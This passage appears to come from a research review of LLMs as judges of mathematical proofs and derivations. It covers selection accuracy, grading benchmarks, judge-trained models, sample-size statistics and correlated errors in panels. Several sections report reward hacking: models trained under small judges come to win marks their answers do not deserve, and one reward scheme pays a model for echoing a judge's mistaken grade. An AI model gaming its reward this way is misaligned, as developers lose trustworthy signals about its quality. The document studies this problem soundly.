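| Accuracy on one pair | Chance of selecting the correct solution |
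|---|---|
| 95% | 86% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 50% (guessing) | 12.5% |

A five-point advantage on single pairs, from 90% to 95%, thus becomes a 13-point advantage in selection.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, found a similar effect in practice. Their benchmark, JETTS, tested ten judges with 7B to 70B parameters on mathematics, programming and instruction following. Each judge chose among ten responses by the same model, one of them the model's default response. The benchmark's measure of helpfulness is

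(accuracy of the judge's choices − accuracy of the default responses) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy of the default responses)

If the default response is right on 50% of problems, at least one of the ten responses is right on 80%, and the judge's choices are right on 56%, the helpfulness is 0.06/0.30 = 0.2. A negative value means the user would do better to keep the default response.

| Judge series | Smallest | Next | Largest |
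|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge | 8B: 0.035 | 12B: 0.013 | 70B: 0.171 |
| Skywork-Critic | 8B: 0.039 | | 70B: 0.177 |
| Prometheus 2 | 7B: −0.107 | | 8×7B: −0.079 |

These averages cover all three subjects, and random selection scores −0.193. The two Skywork judges differ by only about 4 points on RewardBench, yet the larger one is over four times as helpful in selection. This may be partly because one model writes all the candidates in JETTS, as in JudgeBench, so style helps a judge less than on RewardBench.

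In mathematics, judges helped more when they were larger relative to the model that wrote the solutions. A judge a tenth of that model's size made the results worse on average. But even the large judges didn't reliably beat a majority vote over final answers, which needs no judge. The 70B judges beat it mainly when a weak model had written the solutions. This fits the small gains from selection in *From Calculation to Adjudication*. A majority vote doesn't work for proofs without a final answer, so there the alternative to a judge is usually a human expert or a formal proof.

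#### When a stronger judge adds little

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines why a better judge sometimes fails to help. The researchers had 15 models judge one another's solutions to 2,347 mathematical problems with known answers. The judges marked solutions one at a time. The researchers then measured how often the accepted solutions were correct.

GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen 2.5 7B as a judge on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and on solutions by strong models. Both judges recognised correct solutions to easy problems well, but neither judged well on very hard problems. Solutions by strong models contained fewer obvious slips such as self-contradictions, and both judges missed more of the errors that remained. In all three cases, filtering by either judge improved accuracy by at most about 10 points. GPT-4o's small advantage is therefore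 not evidence that a 7B judge is good enough for hard mathematics.

As a judge, Qwen 2.5 72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3 32B. If it accepted 95% of correct solutions by both models, the gap in average reward between correct and wrong solutions would be 0.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.12 for Qwen3 32B. These figures compare two models rather than following one through training, but a model that improves in training may well start to make errors that its judge can't detect, even if the judge stays the same.

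A good judge can also partly make up for weakness in the model that writes the solutions. On a set of 181 fairly easy problems, Gemma 2 27B scored 10.3 points higher than Gemma 2 9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the difference shrank to 2.5 points.

### Selecting full proofs

Dekoninck's team tested ways to select the best of eight proofs that o4-mini had written for each of 60 competition problems. Human experts graded all the proofs, so the results don't rely on final answers. A proof chosen at random was correct 26% of the time. When o4-mini marked each proof separately and picked the best, its choice was correct about 36% of the time. When it compared proofs in pairs and ranked them, its top choice was correct 47% of the time. A knockout tournament, which needs only seven comparisons for eight proofs, came within about 3 points of the full ranking.

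The only judge in this experiment was o4-mini, so the results show the effect of the selection method and not of the judge. It was also judging its own proofs, and most models in the study judged their own proofs less accurately than those of other models. When judging single proofs, o4-mini was right 81.3% of the time on its own and 83.1% to 86.9% of the time on those of three other models. Another judge of similar ability might therefore have selected better.

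The same study did compare many judges on single proofs, and their accuracy varied widely. Qwen3 8B judged 64.4% of the proofs correctly, Qwen3 235B 81.8% and GPT-5 89.3%. Training an 8B model on the corpus raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%, slightly above the 235B model. However, the test proofs came from the same source as the training proofs, and the trained judge was less accurate on proofs from other sources.

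#### Marks, order and the best proof

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) found that its judge, ProofGrader, selected better proofs than tournaments of pairwise comparisons or a judge that only labelled proofs "correct" or "incorrect". ProofGrader takes the median of five marks by o3, which receives a reference solution and a marking scheme. In the test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts marked every proof from 0 to 7. The proofs ProofGrader selected averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for the correct-or-incorrect judge and 4.62 for the best possible selection.

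All the selectors in that test used o3, but Ma and colleagues compared six models as markers on a separate set of 435 proofs. Average excess and tau mean the same as in Ospanov's results, except that tau here compares only proofs of the same problem.

| Judge | Average error with materials | Average excess with materials | Tau with materials | Tau without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
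| GPT-5 | 1.06 | +0.30 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | +0.63 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | +0.73 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | +0.76 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | +1.82 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

The paper's conclusion that the choice of model matters far more than the materials it receives holds for the size of the errors, but selecting among proofs depends only on how the judge orders them. With the reference solution and marking scheme, GPT-4o's average error is more than twice o3's, yet it orders proofs almost as well. Much of its error comes from scoring too generously, which does little harm to the order when it applies to every candidate. Without the materials, the judges differ much more in how well they order proofs, and DeepSeek-R1's order is barely better than chance. Each problem has only three proofs in this set, so small differences in tau, the rank correlation,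 mean little.

Three of these judges, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, also marked their own proofs. They gave them about 0.2 to 0.4 points more than expected, after allowing for each judge's leniency and for how much all three overmark each writer's proofs. A bias of that size could decide a close choice between proofs by different models.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested whether pairwise comparison or separate marking selects better proofs, using GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 235B as judges on both collections of proofs. The better method depended on the judge and the collection. The evidence is limited, because on the 29 problems from Ma's test a single problem changes the score by more than 3 points, and only 14 of those problems had a correct proof among the candidates.

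They suggest combining the methods. With 256 candidate proofs, comparing every pair would take 32,640 calls to the judge, and marking each proof 32 times would take 8,192. A knockout tournament that reduces the field to 16, followed by 32 marks for each survivor, takes about 750 calls. In a preliminary test on one hard olympiad problem, this procedure selected a correct proof half the time, while a simpler baseline never did.

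### When most candidates are wrong

Mahdavi's team also used GPT-5 to grade proofs of two very hard olympiad problems. GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model, had written 24 candidate proofs for each, and all 48 had serious errors. GPT-5 accepted seven of them, so its accuracy was 41/48, or 85.4% (the paper prints 87.2%). When correct proofs are rare, a judge with this accuracy can still accept more wrong proofs than correct ones.

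Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate proofs are correct and GPT-5 accepts 90% of those, or 45. If it accepts 7/48 of the flawed proofs, it also accepts about 139 of the other 950. Only about a quarter of the accepted proofs (45 of 184) are then correct. If half of the candidates were correct, the same error rates would make 86% of the accepted proofs correct.

With a sample of only 48, the true rate of false acceptance could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 27%. In the example, 40% of accepted proofs would be correct at the lower rate and 15% at the higher rate. The uncertainty is probably even greater because the proofs cover only two problems.

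Asking GPT-5 five times and taking the majority verdict didn't stop it from accepting flawed proofs. If its errors were random, with the same chance of accepting each of the 48 flawed proofs, a majority of five would have accepted only about one of them. The errors must have been largely systematic, with GPT-5 repeatedly accepting the same flawed proofs. Giving it a correct solution didn't help either.

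#### What prompts and training change

How often a judge accepts incorrect proofs depends heavily on its prompt. Mahdavi and colleagues gave Qwen3 30B three different prompts on a difficult collection of 204 proofs, few of them correct. With two of the prompts, it accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18% and 23% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With the third, stricter prompt, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

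The researchers then trained the judge by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human one. This nearly eliminated the differences between prompts. With the prompt that had scored 23%, 54% of the proofs the judge accepted were now correct, and it still accepted 95% of all correct proofs. With the strict prompt, the figures were 50% and 96%.

Mahdavi and colleagues also tested whether the judge had become better at mathematics by having it assess solutions to 19 hard problems with known answers. Half of the solutions to each problem had the right answer. Among the solutions the judge accepted, the share with the right answer rose by only about 2 percentage points, which was within the noise. They suspect that the judge had mainly learned to recognise signs of a poor proof, such as missing justifications.

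By their figures, training also narrowed the reward gap with the original prompt, where the judge had improved so much on proofs. The untrained judge accepted 67% of solutions with the right answer and about 44% of those with a wrong one, a gap of 0.23. The trained judge accepted 17% and 10%, a gap of 0.07. With the strict prompt, the gap rose slightly after training, from 0.07 to 0.11. Some of the trained judge's extra rejections may be justified, since a right answer can follow from flawed reasoning. But a developer who chose the trained judge for its better proof verdicts could end up with a weaker signal on these problems.

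### Training models under larger and smaller judges

Training a model with a judge, unlike using the judge only to select solutions, changes the model that writes them. The model adapts to the judge, so an error that rarely matters at first can become common. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general instructions with no focus on mathematics.

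The standard for good answers was gpt-oss-120b, and the judges were Qwen3 models fine-tuned to imitate its marks from 0 to 9. Judges with 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters gave a mark without reasoning. Other judges reasoned first, and the main comparison covers those with 4B and 8B parameters. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three small models, and gpt-oss-120b marked those models' answers at regular intervals.

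Every judge that didn't reason eventually gave very high scores to the models trained with it, while those models' scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14B judge. With reasoning judges, they kept rising.

| Judge supplying the reward | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training | Marks from gpt-oss-120b during training |
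|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with marking criteria | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning, without examples of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |

The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the standard slightly less than the 14B judge did (agreement is a chance-corrected score on which 100 is perfect), but training with it led to much higher marks. A test on fixed answers can therefore rank two judges in the wrong order for training, because it doesn't include the answers that the model will learn to write.

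The 8B reasoning judge, which wrote about 980 tokens before giving each mark, was also better for training than versions that wrote about 200 or 43 tokens. The 43-token version led to the sharpest decline.

But when Liu and colleagues read the output of their highest-scoring model, they found it had learned to win high marks its answers didn't deserve, from gpt-oss-120b and also from GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark. The 4B and 8B judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they may have inherited its weaknesses. The study is therefore good evidence that reasoning judges bring a model closer to what the standard rewards, but only weak evidence that its answers improve.

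#### The cost of pairwise rewards

Liu's team also trained Llama 3.1 8B with judges that compare two answers. The training method generates eight answers to each instruction and rewards each answer by the share of the other seven that it beats. Scoring eight answers separately takes eight calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. On the same hardware, training with comparisons took about six times as long. As with separate marks, the model declined under the judge that didn't reason and earned high marks under the one that did.

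The 2q − 1 formula extends to this kind of reward. If a group contains G solutions and the judge chooses at random between two correct or two flawed ones, the expected gap between a correct solution and a flawed one is

(2q − 1) × G / (2(G − 1))

The gap equals 2q − 1 for two solutions, which is 0.6 when q = 0.8. For eight solutions and the same q, it shrinks to 0.34, but each reward now averages seven verdicts, so random errors affect it less.

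### Training models to write proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how they trained a model on a judge's verdicts about full proofs. They first trained the judge to mark proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, rewarding it more the closer its mark was to a human expert's. But this meant the judge could be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right mark even if the error it reported wasn't there.

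To close it, they trained another model to check whether the errors the judge reported were real, and made this check part of the judge's reward. The checking model's average quality score for the judge's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of the judge's marks stayed the same, so the reward for a proof was probably no more accurate than before.

They then trained a model to write proofs and to mark its own work. Its total reward was

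0.76 × (judge's mark) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

The accuracy term is 1 minus the distance between the model's own mark and the judge's, multiplied by a score for the quality of its explanation. The table assumes full marks for the explanation.

| Judge's mark | Model's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
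| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that can't find a proof gets a higher reward for saying so than for claiming success, but the reward depends on the judge's grade for the proof. If the judge wrongly gives a flawed proof full marks, the model gets 1.00 for agreeing and only 0.76 for pointing out the flaw, so training rewards it for making the same mistake as the judge.

As the model improved, Shao and colleagues retrained the judge on the model's new proofs. They had the judge examine each proof many times and counted an error only if the checking model confirmed it. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human marking entirely. Retraining addresses errors that stronger models make and a fixed judge misses, but if every examination overlooked an error, the flawed proof would enter the new training data marked as correct.

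The final system did well by human standards. Experts found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Those results relied on a very large search, with at least 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each. They show that training on a judge's marks can be part of a successful system, but not how much the judge contributed or whether a larger or smaller one would have done better.

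*QED-Nano* (2026) describes a 4B model that learned to write olympiad proofs partly through reinforcement learning on a grader's marks, and names a stricter grader as a possible improvement. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a 35B judge with rewards from a checking model. Its final procedure accepts a proof only if all eight separate assessments accept it, and it outperformed GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting in judging proofs. The comparison did not test what a model would learn from the procedure's verdicts.

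Almost no research has tested how the judge's family affects training. All of Liu's trained judges were Qwen3 models. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the proof-writing model started as a copy of the judge, so the two probably missed many of the same errors. No published study appears to have trained the same model on derivations under judges from different families, so it is unknown whether a judge from another family would catch errors that a related one rewards.

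## How can one test whether a judge is robust across model families?

A judge is robust across model families if it picks the correct derivation about equally often whichever families wrote the two solutions. We can also call a research finding robust if it still holds when the judge is replaced with one from another family. Testing either requires judges of several sizes from several families, solutions by models from the same families, and expert marks for every solution. In a study that varies only some of these, a difference in size, age or test material can easily look like a difference between families.

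### Separating size from release and training

An audit of 21 judges from nine providers by Norman and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell how much of a gap between two judges comes from size, release date, training or reasoning. The table shows how well OpenAI judges agree with the correct labels on JudgeBench, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Only 56 of the 350 pairs are mathematical. OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes, but the mini versions are presumably smaller.

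| Release | Full model | Mini version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.309 | 0.325 | −0.016 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0.487 | 0.466 | +0.021 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.606 | 0.372 | +0.234 |

GPT-5.4 scores 0.281 higher than GPT-4o mini, but how much of that difference is attributed to size depends on which release is used to measure the effect of size. GPT-4o scores 0.016 lower than GPT-4o mini, while GPT-5.4 scores 0.234 higher than GPT-5.4 mini. Both calculations are correct, because the full model's advantage varies by release. It may also depend on reasoning, which the researchers switched off for both GPT-5.4 models.

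Comparing several sizes from one family (a size ladder) avoids some of this. The models have the same developer and, if they came out together, probably share much of their training data. But developers sometimes train small models on the output of large ones, or refine each size differently, and outsiders rarely know the details. The models can still differ in how long they reason. It is also unclear which parameter count matters when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as Qwen3 30B does. Results from one family may not hold in others. In the 2024 test on pairs of solutions, the largest judge was the best in the Llama family but not in the Qwen or Gemma families.

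Researchers can test judges of several sizes from each of several model families, give every judge the same limits on reasoning, and report each judge's total parameters, active parameters and tokens written. Including an earlier release of the same sizes would help separate the effects of model size from those of model age.

Differences between families can also reflect release date and price. In the audit, three Anthropic judges average 0.770 on JudgeBench and three OpenAI flagships average 0.467. But the Anthropic models date from October 2025 to February 2026, while the OpenAI models go back to May 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out a month apart at similar prices, score 0.782 and 0.606. Matching dates and prices reduces the gap from 30 points to 18.

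Even that compares only two models, which may not be typical of their families. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own test, which used one model from each of two families to write answers and score them against a rubric. Judges running on 5.6 Luna gave its own answers 0.874 on average and Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Judges running on Sonnet 5 gave Luna's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. Neither model clearly favours its own answers, but with one model per family, the test can't distinguish a family's preferences from those of the particular model tested.

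The number of families tested also matters. If a result holds in only half of all model families, a study of four randomly chosen families would still find it in all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Finding a result in all four is therefore compatible with its failing in almost half of the untested families.

### How many pairs does a comparison need?

Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, needed a judge to compare responses from models they had steered in different ways. They tried Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and an unnamed commercial model on pairs with known preferences. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

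| Test | Pairs | GLM-5.1 right | Commercial model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20 | 14 (70%) | 10 (50%) |
| Common misconceptions | 20 | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) |
| Technical questions | 40 | 26 (65%) | 26 (65%) |
| Total | 80 | 52 (65%) | 52 (65%) |

GLM-5.1 was chosen over the commercial model because the commercial model scored no better than chance on mathematics. Yet each judge was right on 52 of the 80 pairs overall, and they differed by only four of the 20 mathematics pairs. The 95% intervals for mathematics run from about 48% to 85% for GLM-5.1 and from 30% to 70% for the commercial model.

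Comparing the judges pair by pair would help, but not enough to establish that one is more accurate. The clearest possible result would be that GLM-5.1 was right on every pair the commercial model got right, plus four more. Even if the judges were equally good, four such differences would all favor the same judge 2 × 0.5⁴ = 12.5% of the time.

Only GLM-5.1's pooled score of 52 out of 80 is convincingly above chance, since random guessing would do at least as well about 0.5% of the time. The researchers describe its three separate scores as clearly above chance, but guessing would do at least as well 6% of the time on the mathematics pairs, 25% on the misconceptions and 4% on the technical questions.

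The number of pairs needed to compare two judges, if each sees a separate sample, is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

per judge, where p₁ and p₂ are their true accuracies. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For accuracies of 80% and 85%, n is about 900.

Giving both judges the same pairs can reduce the number of pairs needed, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison. If exactly one judge is right on 10% of pairs, about 310 pairs are enough. If the judges' errors are independent, exactly one is right on 29% of pairs, and using the same pairs for both no longer reduces the number needed.

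These figures hold only if the pairs are independent, which they aren't if several come from the same problem. A judge that misunderstands a problem may misjudge every pair of solutions to it. If each problem supplies m pairs and the correlation between outcomes on the same problem is r, a sample of n pairs is equivalent to n / [1 + (m − 1)r] independent pairs. With ten pairs per problem and r = 0.2, 900 pairs are equivalent to about 320 independent ones. At the same correlation, the 48 olympiad solutions that Ospanov and colleagues used, eight for each of six problems, are equivalent to about 20.

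Adding new problems helps more than adding solutions to the same ones. Researchers who estimate uncertainty by resampling should resample whole problems so that pairs from the same problem stay together.

Testing for own-family preference takes even more data, because it compares two differences to see whether the gap between two sources of solutions changes with the judge's family. For the same total number of verdicts, the standard error of this estimate is about twice that of a simple difference between two halves of the data, so equal precision requires about four times as many verdicts.

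### Why agreement can flatter a judge

Kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement expected by chance. Norman's team computed it for their 21 judges on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgments in all. On MT-Bench, the judges matched human preferences on 79% to 85% of the pairs where people named a winner, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between agreement and kappa ranged from 34 to 41 points.

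The researchers attribute the gap between 85% agreement and the reported kappa of about 0.48 to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If the three possible verdicts (first, second and tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third and kappa would be 0.78. The paper's agreement figures leave out pairs that people called ties, while its kappas appear to include them. Suppose people call 19% of pairs ties and a judge never does. Over all pairs, the judge agrees with people on 0.85 × 0.81 = 69%. Chance agreement is 0.81/2 = 40.5%, so kappa is (0.69 − 0.405)/(1 − 0.405) = 0.48. Much of the gap could therefore come from judges that name a winner when people see a tie.

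When exactly one derivation in each pair is correct, kappa adds little information beyond accuracy. If the correct derivation is equally likely to come first or second, chance agreement is 50% for any judge that always names a winner. Kappa is then 2q − 1, where q is accuracy, so both measures rank judges in the same order.

When judges grade single proofs and most of the proofs are flawed, ranking the judges by kappa instead of percentage agreement can change the order. Suppose 80 of 100 proofs are flawed. One judge rejects every proof and agrees with the experts on 80%. Another accepts 15 of the 20 correct proofs and rejects 60 of the 80 flawed ones, so it agrees with the experts on 75%. The first judge has a kappa of 0 and the second has a kappa of 0.39, so the second ranks higher by kappa. Publishing how many correct and how many flawed proofs each judge accepted and rejected would let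 readers calculate either measure.

#### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

Norman and colleagues also found that a judge's rank varied greatly between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a shift of 15 places, although the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. MiniMax M2.7 moved the other way, from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. The paper says Claude Opus 4.6 was too, but its results table places two other judges between Gemini and Claude on RewardBench, which puts Claude outside the top three.

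Chance accounts for some of the changes in rank. All 21 judges lie within 13.5 points of kappa on MT-Bench, with less than a point between neighbours on average, while sampling error on each kappa is about 3 points either way. On JudgeBench they spread over 60 points. The rankings also differ because MT-Bench measures general human preferences, while JudgeBench measures correctness. A high rank on general questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will judge derivations well.

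#### What high repeatability leaves out

Qwen3 8B had the highest repeatability in the audit, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but also the largest position bias. The audit showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias as how far the share of verdicts for the answer shown first was from 50%. For Qwen3 8B, the difference was 19.2 percentage points.

This figure implies a minimum number of flips. When a judge keeps its preference after a swap, it gives one verdict to the first position and one to the second. Only flips can create an imbalance, so a bias of b means the judge flips on at least 2b of the pairs, provided it always names a winner. Qwen3 8B must therefore have flipped on at least 38% of the pairs.

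A small position bias doesn't show that a judge rarely changes its verdict when the answers are swapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a position bias of only 0.2 points, but flips towards the first answer can cancel flips towards the second, so researchers should report the flip rate alongside the bias. Repeatability was likely to be high in this audit because it used a temperature of zero.

The paper recommends five checks before anyone uses a judge: correcting agreement for chance, swapping the order of the solutions, repeating each question at least three times, using at least two benchmarks, and looking for position bias when repeatability is high. None of these checks varies which model wrote the solutions, so a judge could pass all five and still favour solutions from its own model family.

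### Comparing judges on equally difficult pairs

Suppose a judge keeps its preference after the two derivations swap positions on 70% of hard pairs and 95% of easy ones. Its position consistency is then 75% on a test with 80% hard pairs and 90% on a test with 20% hard pairs. If one study used the first test for a Qwen judge and another used the second for a Llama judge, the 15-point gap could come entirely from the difference in the share of hard pairs.

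Difficulty affects real judges differently. In Norman's audit, Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. GPT-4o mini went from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped about 40% less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

Brocai and Becker tested a smaller and a larger judge from each of three families and give separate figures for close and distant pairs. The table shows their results on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding. The last column is the rank correlation between the judge's ranking and the teachers'.

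| Judge | Consistency, all pairs | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter | Match with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

The two GPT judges are about equally consistent overall, but the larger one matches the teachers much better. The larger judge is more consistent on distant pairs and less consistent on close ones, and these differences nearly cancel out. On a second set of texts, which were student essays, the smaller judge was more consistent overall (79% against 73%), but the two ranked the essays equally well.

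Gemma 3 4B, an extreme case, flips on 78% of pairs, but its ranking is almost as good as that of GPT-5.4 nano. Each flip counts as a tie, and across thousands of comparisons the remaining verdicts are enough to rank the texts. It would be nearly useless for choosing between two particular derivations, because it flips on most pairs.

Brocai and Becker also simulated judges that each agreed with people on exactly 60% of comparisons but disagreed with them on different ones. Judges whose disagreements fell mostly on distant pairs produced much worse rankings. Two judges with the same agreement rate can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for ranking models.

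The difficulty of comparing a pair of derivations depends on how hard the decisive error is to find, and that error can be a single wrong sign. Researchers could measure a pair's difficulty by giving several experts a fixed time to find the error and counting how many miss it. They could also plant errors of known types. They shouldn't define hard pairs as those the tested judges get wrong, because those judges would then do badly on hard pairs partly by definition.

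Once each pair has a difficulty level, researchers can report accuracy and consistency at every level, then average the results across levels using the same weights for all judges. If every level has equal weight, the judge in the first example scores 82.5% on both tests.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Using a panel of judges is an obvious way to reduce dependence on one family. If three judges are each right on 80% of pairs and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right on

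0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of them. If they all fail on the same pairs, the vote stays at 80%. It can even fall to 70%. That happens if each possible pair of judges errs together on a different tenth of the test, because every judge is then wrong on 20% of pairs but the majority is wrong on 30%.

For judges with the same accuracy a, the correlation between their errors is

ρ = (share of pairs on which both are wrong − (1 − a)²) / (a(1 − a))

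If two judges with 80% accuracy agree on 90% of pairs, they are both wrong on 15%, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is (0.15 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.69. High agreement alone doesn't show that judges' errors are correlated, because two judges with 95% accuracy and independent errors would also agree on about 90% of pairs.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) models how such correlations arise. Problems differ in difficulty, so LLMs tend to fail on the same ones. An LLM's chance of being right varies between problems according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with mean a. For three judges that are each right 80% of the time, the model gives these accuracies for their majority vote.

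| Error correlation | Majority right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.1 | 87.1% |
| 0.3 | 83.6% |
| 0.6 | 81.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes more than half of the benefit of voting.

#### A jury that solves instead of judging

Liu's panel contained Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Qwen3 235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Each panel model then solved the problem without seeing the candidates, and the panel's most common answer determined which one to select. This method selected a correct candidate on 72.6% of 674 olympiad problems, compared with 65.4% for taking the most common answer among the candidates and 62.2% for having a single model score them. A perfect selector would have reached 79.1%.

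The panel might have done better because its members' errors were less alike, or because some of its members were better solvers than Qwen3 235B. Liu reports that different models also did better in experiments that matched their accuracy, which supports the first explanation.

The method fails when all the models reach the same wrong answer. If a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer with probability s, the chance that all M models agree on it is

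s^M × (1 − a)k/k × ((1 − a)k + 1)/(k + 1) × … × ((1 − a)k + M − 1)/(k + M − 1)

where k = 1/ρ − 1. The fractions multiply to the chance that all M models are wrong. With three models, a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.3, that chance is 5.0%. If s is 0.3, they unanimously agree on a wrong answer on only 0.027 × 0.05 ≈ 0.14% of problems.

Judges that choose between two derivations lack this protection. When exactly one derivation is correct, only one choice is wrong, so s is 1. Three judges with the same accuracy and correlation would unanimously pick the flawed derivation on 5% of pairs. Liu's results are therefore encouraging for problems with many possible answers, but a panel of pairwise judges would probably gain less from combining families.

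All models gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, and on 0.4% of MATH problems. On the olympiad problems the rate was 4.0%, higher than the 3.0% on GPQA, a science test that Liu singles out for shared misconceptions. Liu nevertheless describes the rate in competition mathematics as near zero.

To test whether judges from the same family share errors, researchers need labelled pairs of derivations and judges of similar accuracy. They can then compare how strongly errors correlate within families and across them. Raw disagreement is less informative. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, judges' scores differed by an average of 0.021 within a family and 0.039 across families, but two related judges may agree because they are both right.

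#### Weighting judges without known answers

Panels often give every judge an equal vote, although some judges are much better than others. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate the quality of the candidate models and the reliability of the judges together. In their model, judge k prefers model i to model j with probability

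1 / (1 + e^(−γ_k(s_i − s_j)))

where s_i and s_j are the models' strengths and γ_k is the judge's discrimination, or sensitivity to differences in strength. If i is stronger than j by 1, a judge with γ = 2 prefers it 88% of the time and a judge with γ = 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes γ = 1 for every judge.

The method chooses the strengths and sensitivities that make the observed verdicts most likely. In simulations with judges of unequal sensitivity, the standard model's confidence intervals missed the true strengths more often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals narrowed while the bias in the estimates remained. The judge-aware model's intervals covered the true values about 95% of the time, as they should.

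These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- All judges respond to one shared ranking of the models.
- Every judge prefers the stronger model more often than not, so γ is positive.
- Comparisons are independent, and every judge has some chance of seeing every pair of models.
- A judge's preference depends only on the models' strengths and its own sensitivity, so the equation has no term for order or family.

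Own-family preference violates the first and last assumptions. Suppose four of five judges belong to one family and favour its style. The method may treat that style as strength and assign a low γ to the fifth judge, even if it is the only one that bases its verdicts on the mathematics. The researchers warn that γ measures discrimination relative to the estimated ranking, not correctness.

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar model that uses the probabilities behind each verdict. On text-generation tasks, its reliability estimates correlate strongly with how often a judge's preferences form cycles. Checking for cycles helps identify erratic judges, but it would miss a judge that always chose the longer derivation, because ranking by length never produces a cycle.

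Researchers could identify such a judge using expert labels. They could also add terms for order and own-family preference to the equation, but to estimate those terms, they would need every family to judge both its own solutions and the other families' solutions.

### When a change of judge makes little difference

Some studies suggest that the judge's family hardly matters. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) had LLMs score texts on written criteria, then trained a model to predict people's preferences from the scores. On mathematics, using judges from six families changed the AUC by at most 0.023. AUC is the chance that a preferred text scores higher than one that isn't preferred, and guessing gives 0.5. More capable judges did better whatever their family, and moving from Llama 8B to 70B helped slightly.

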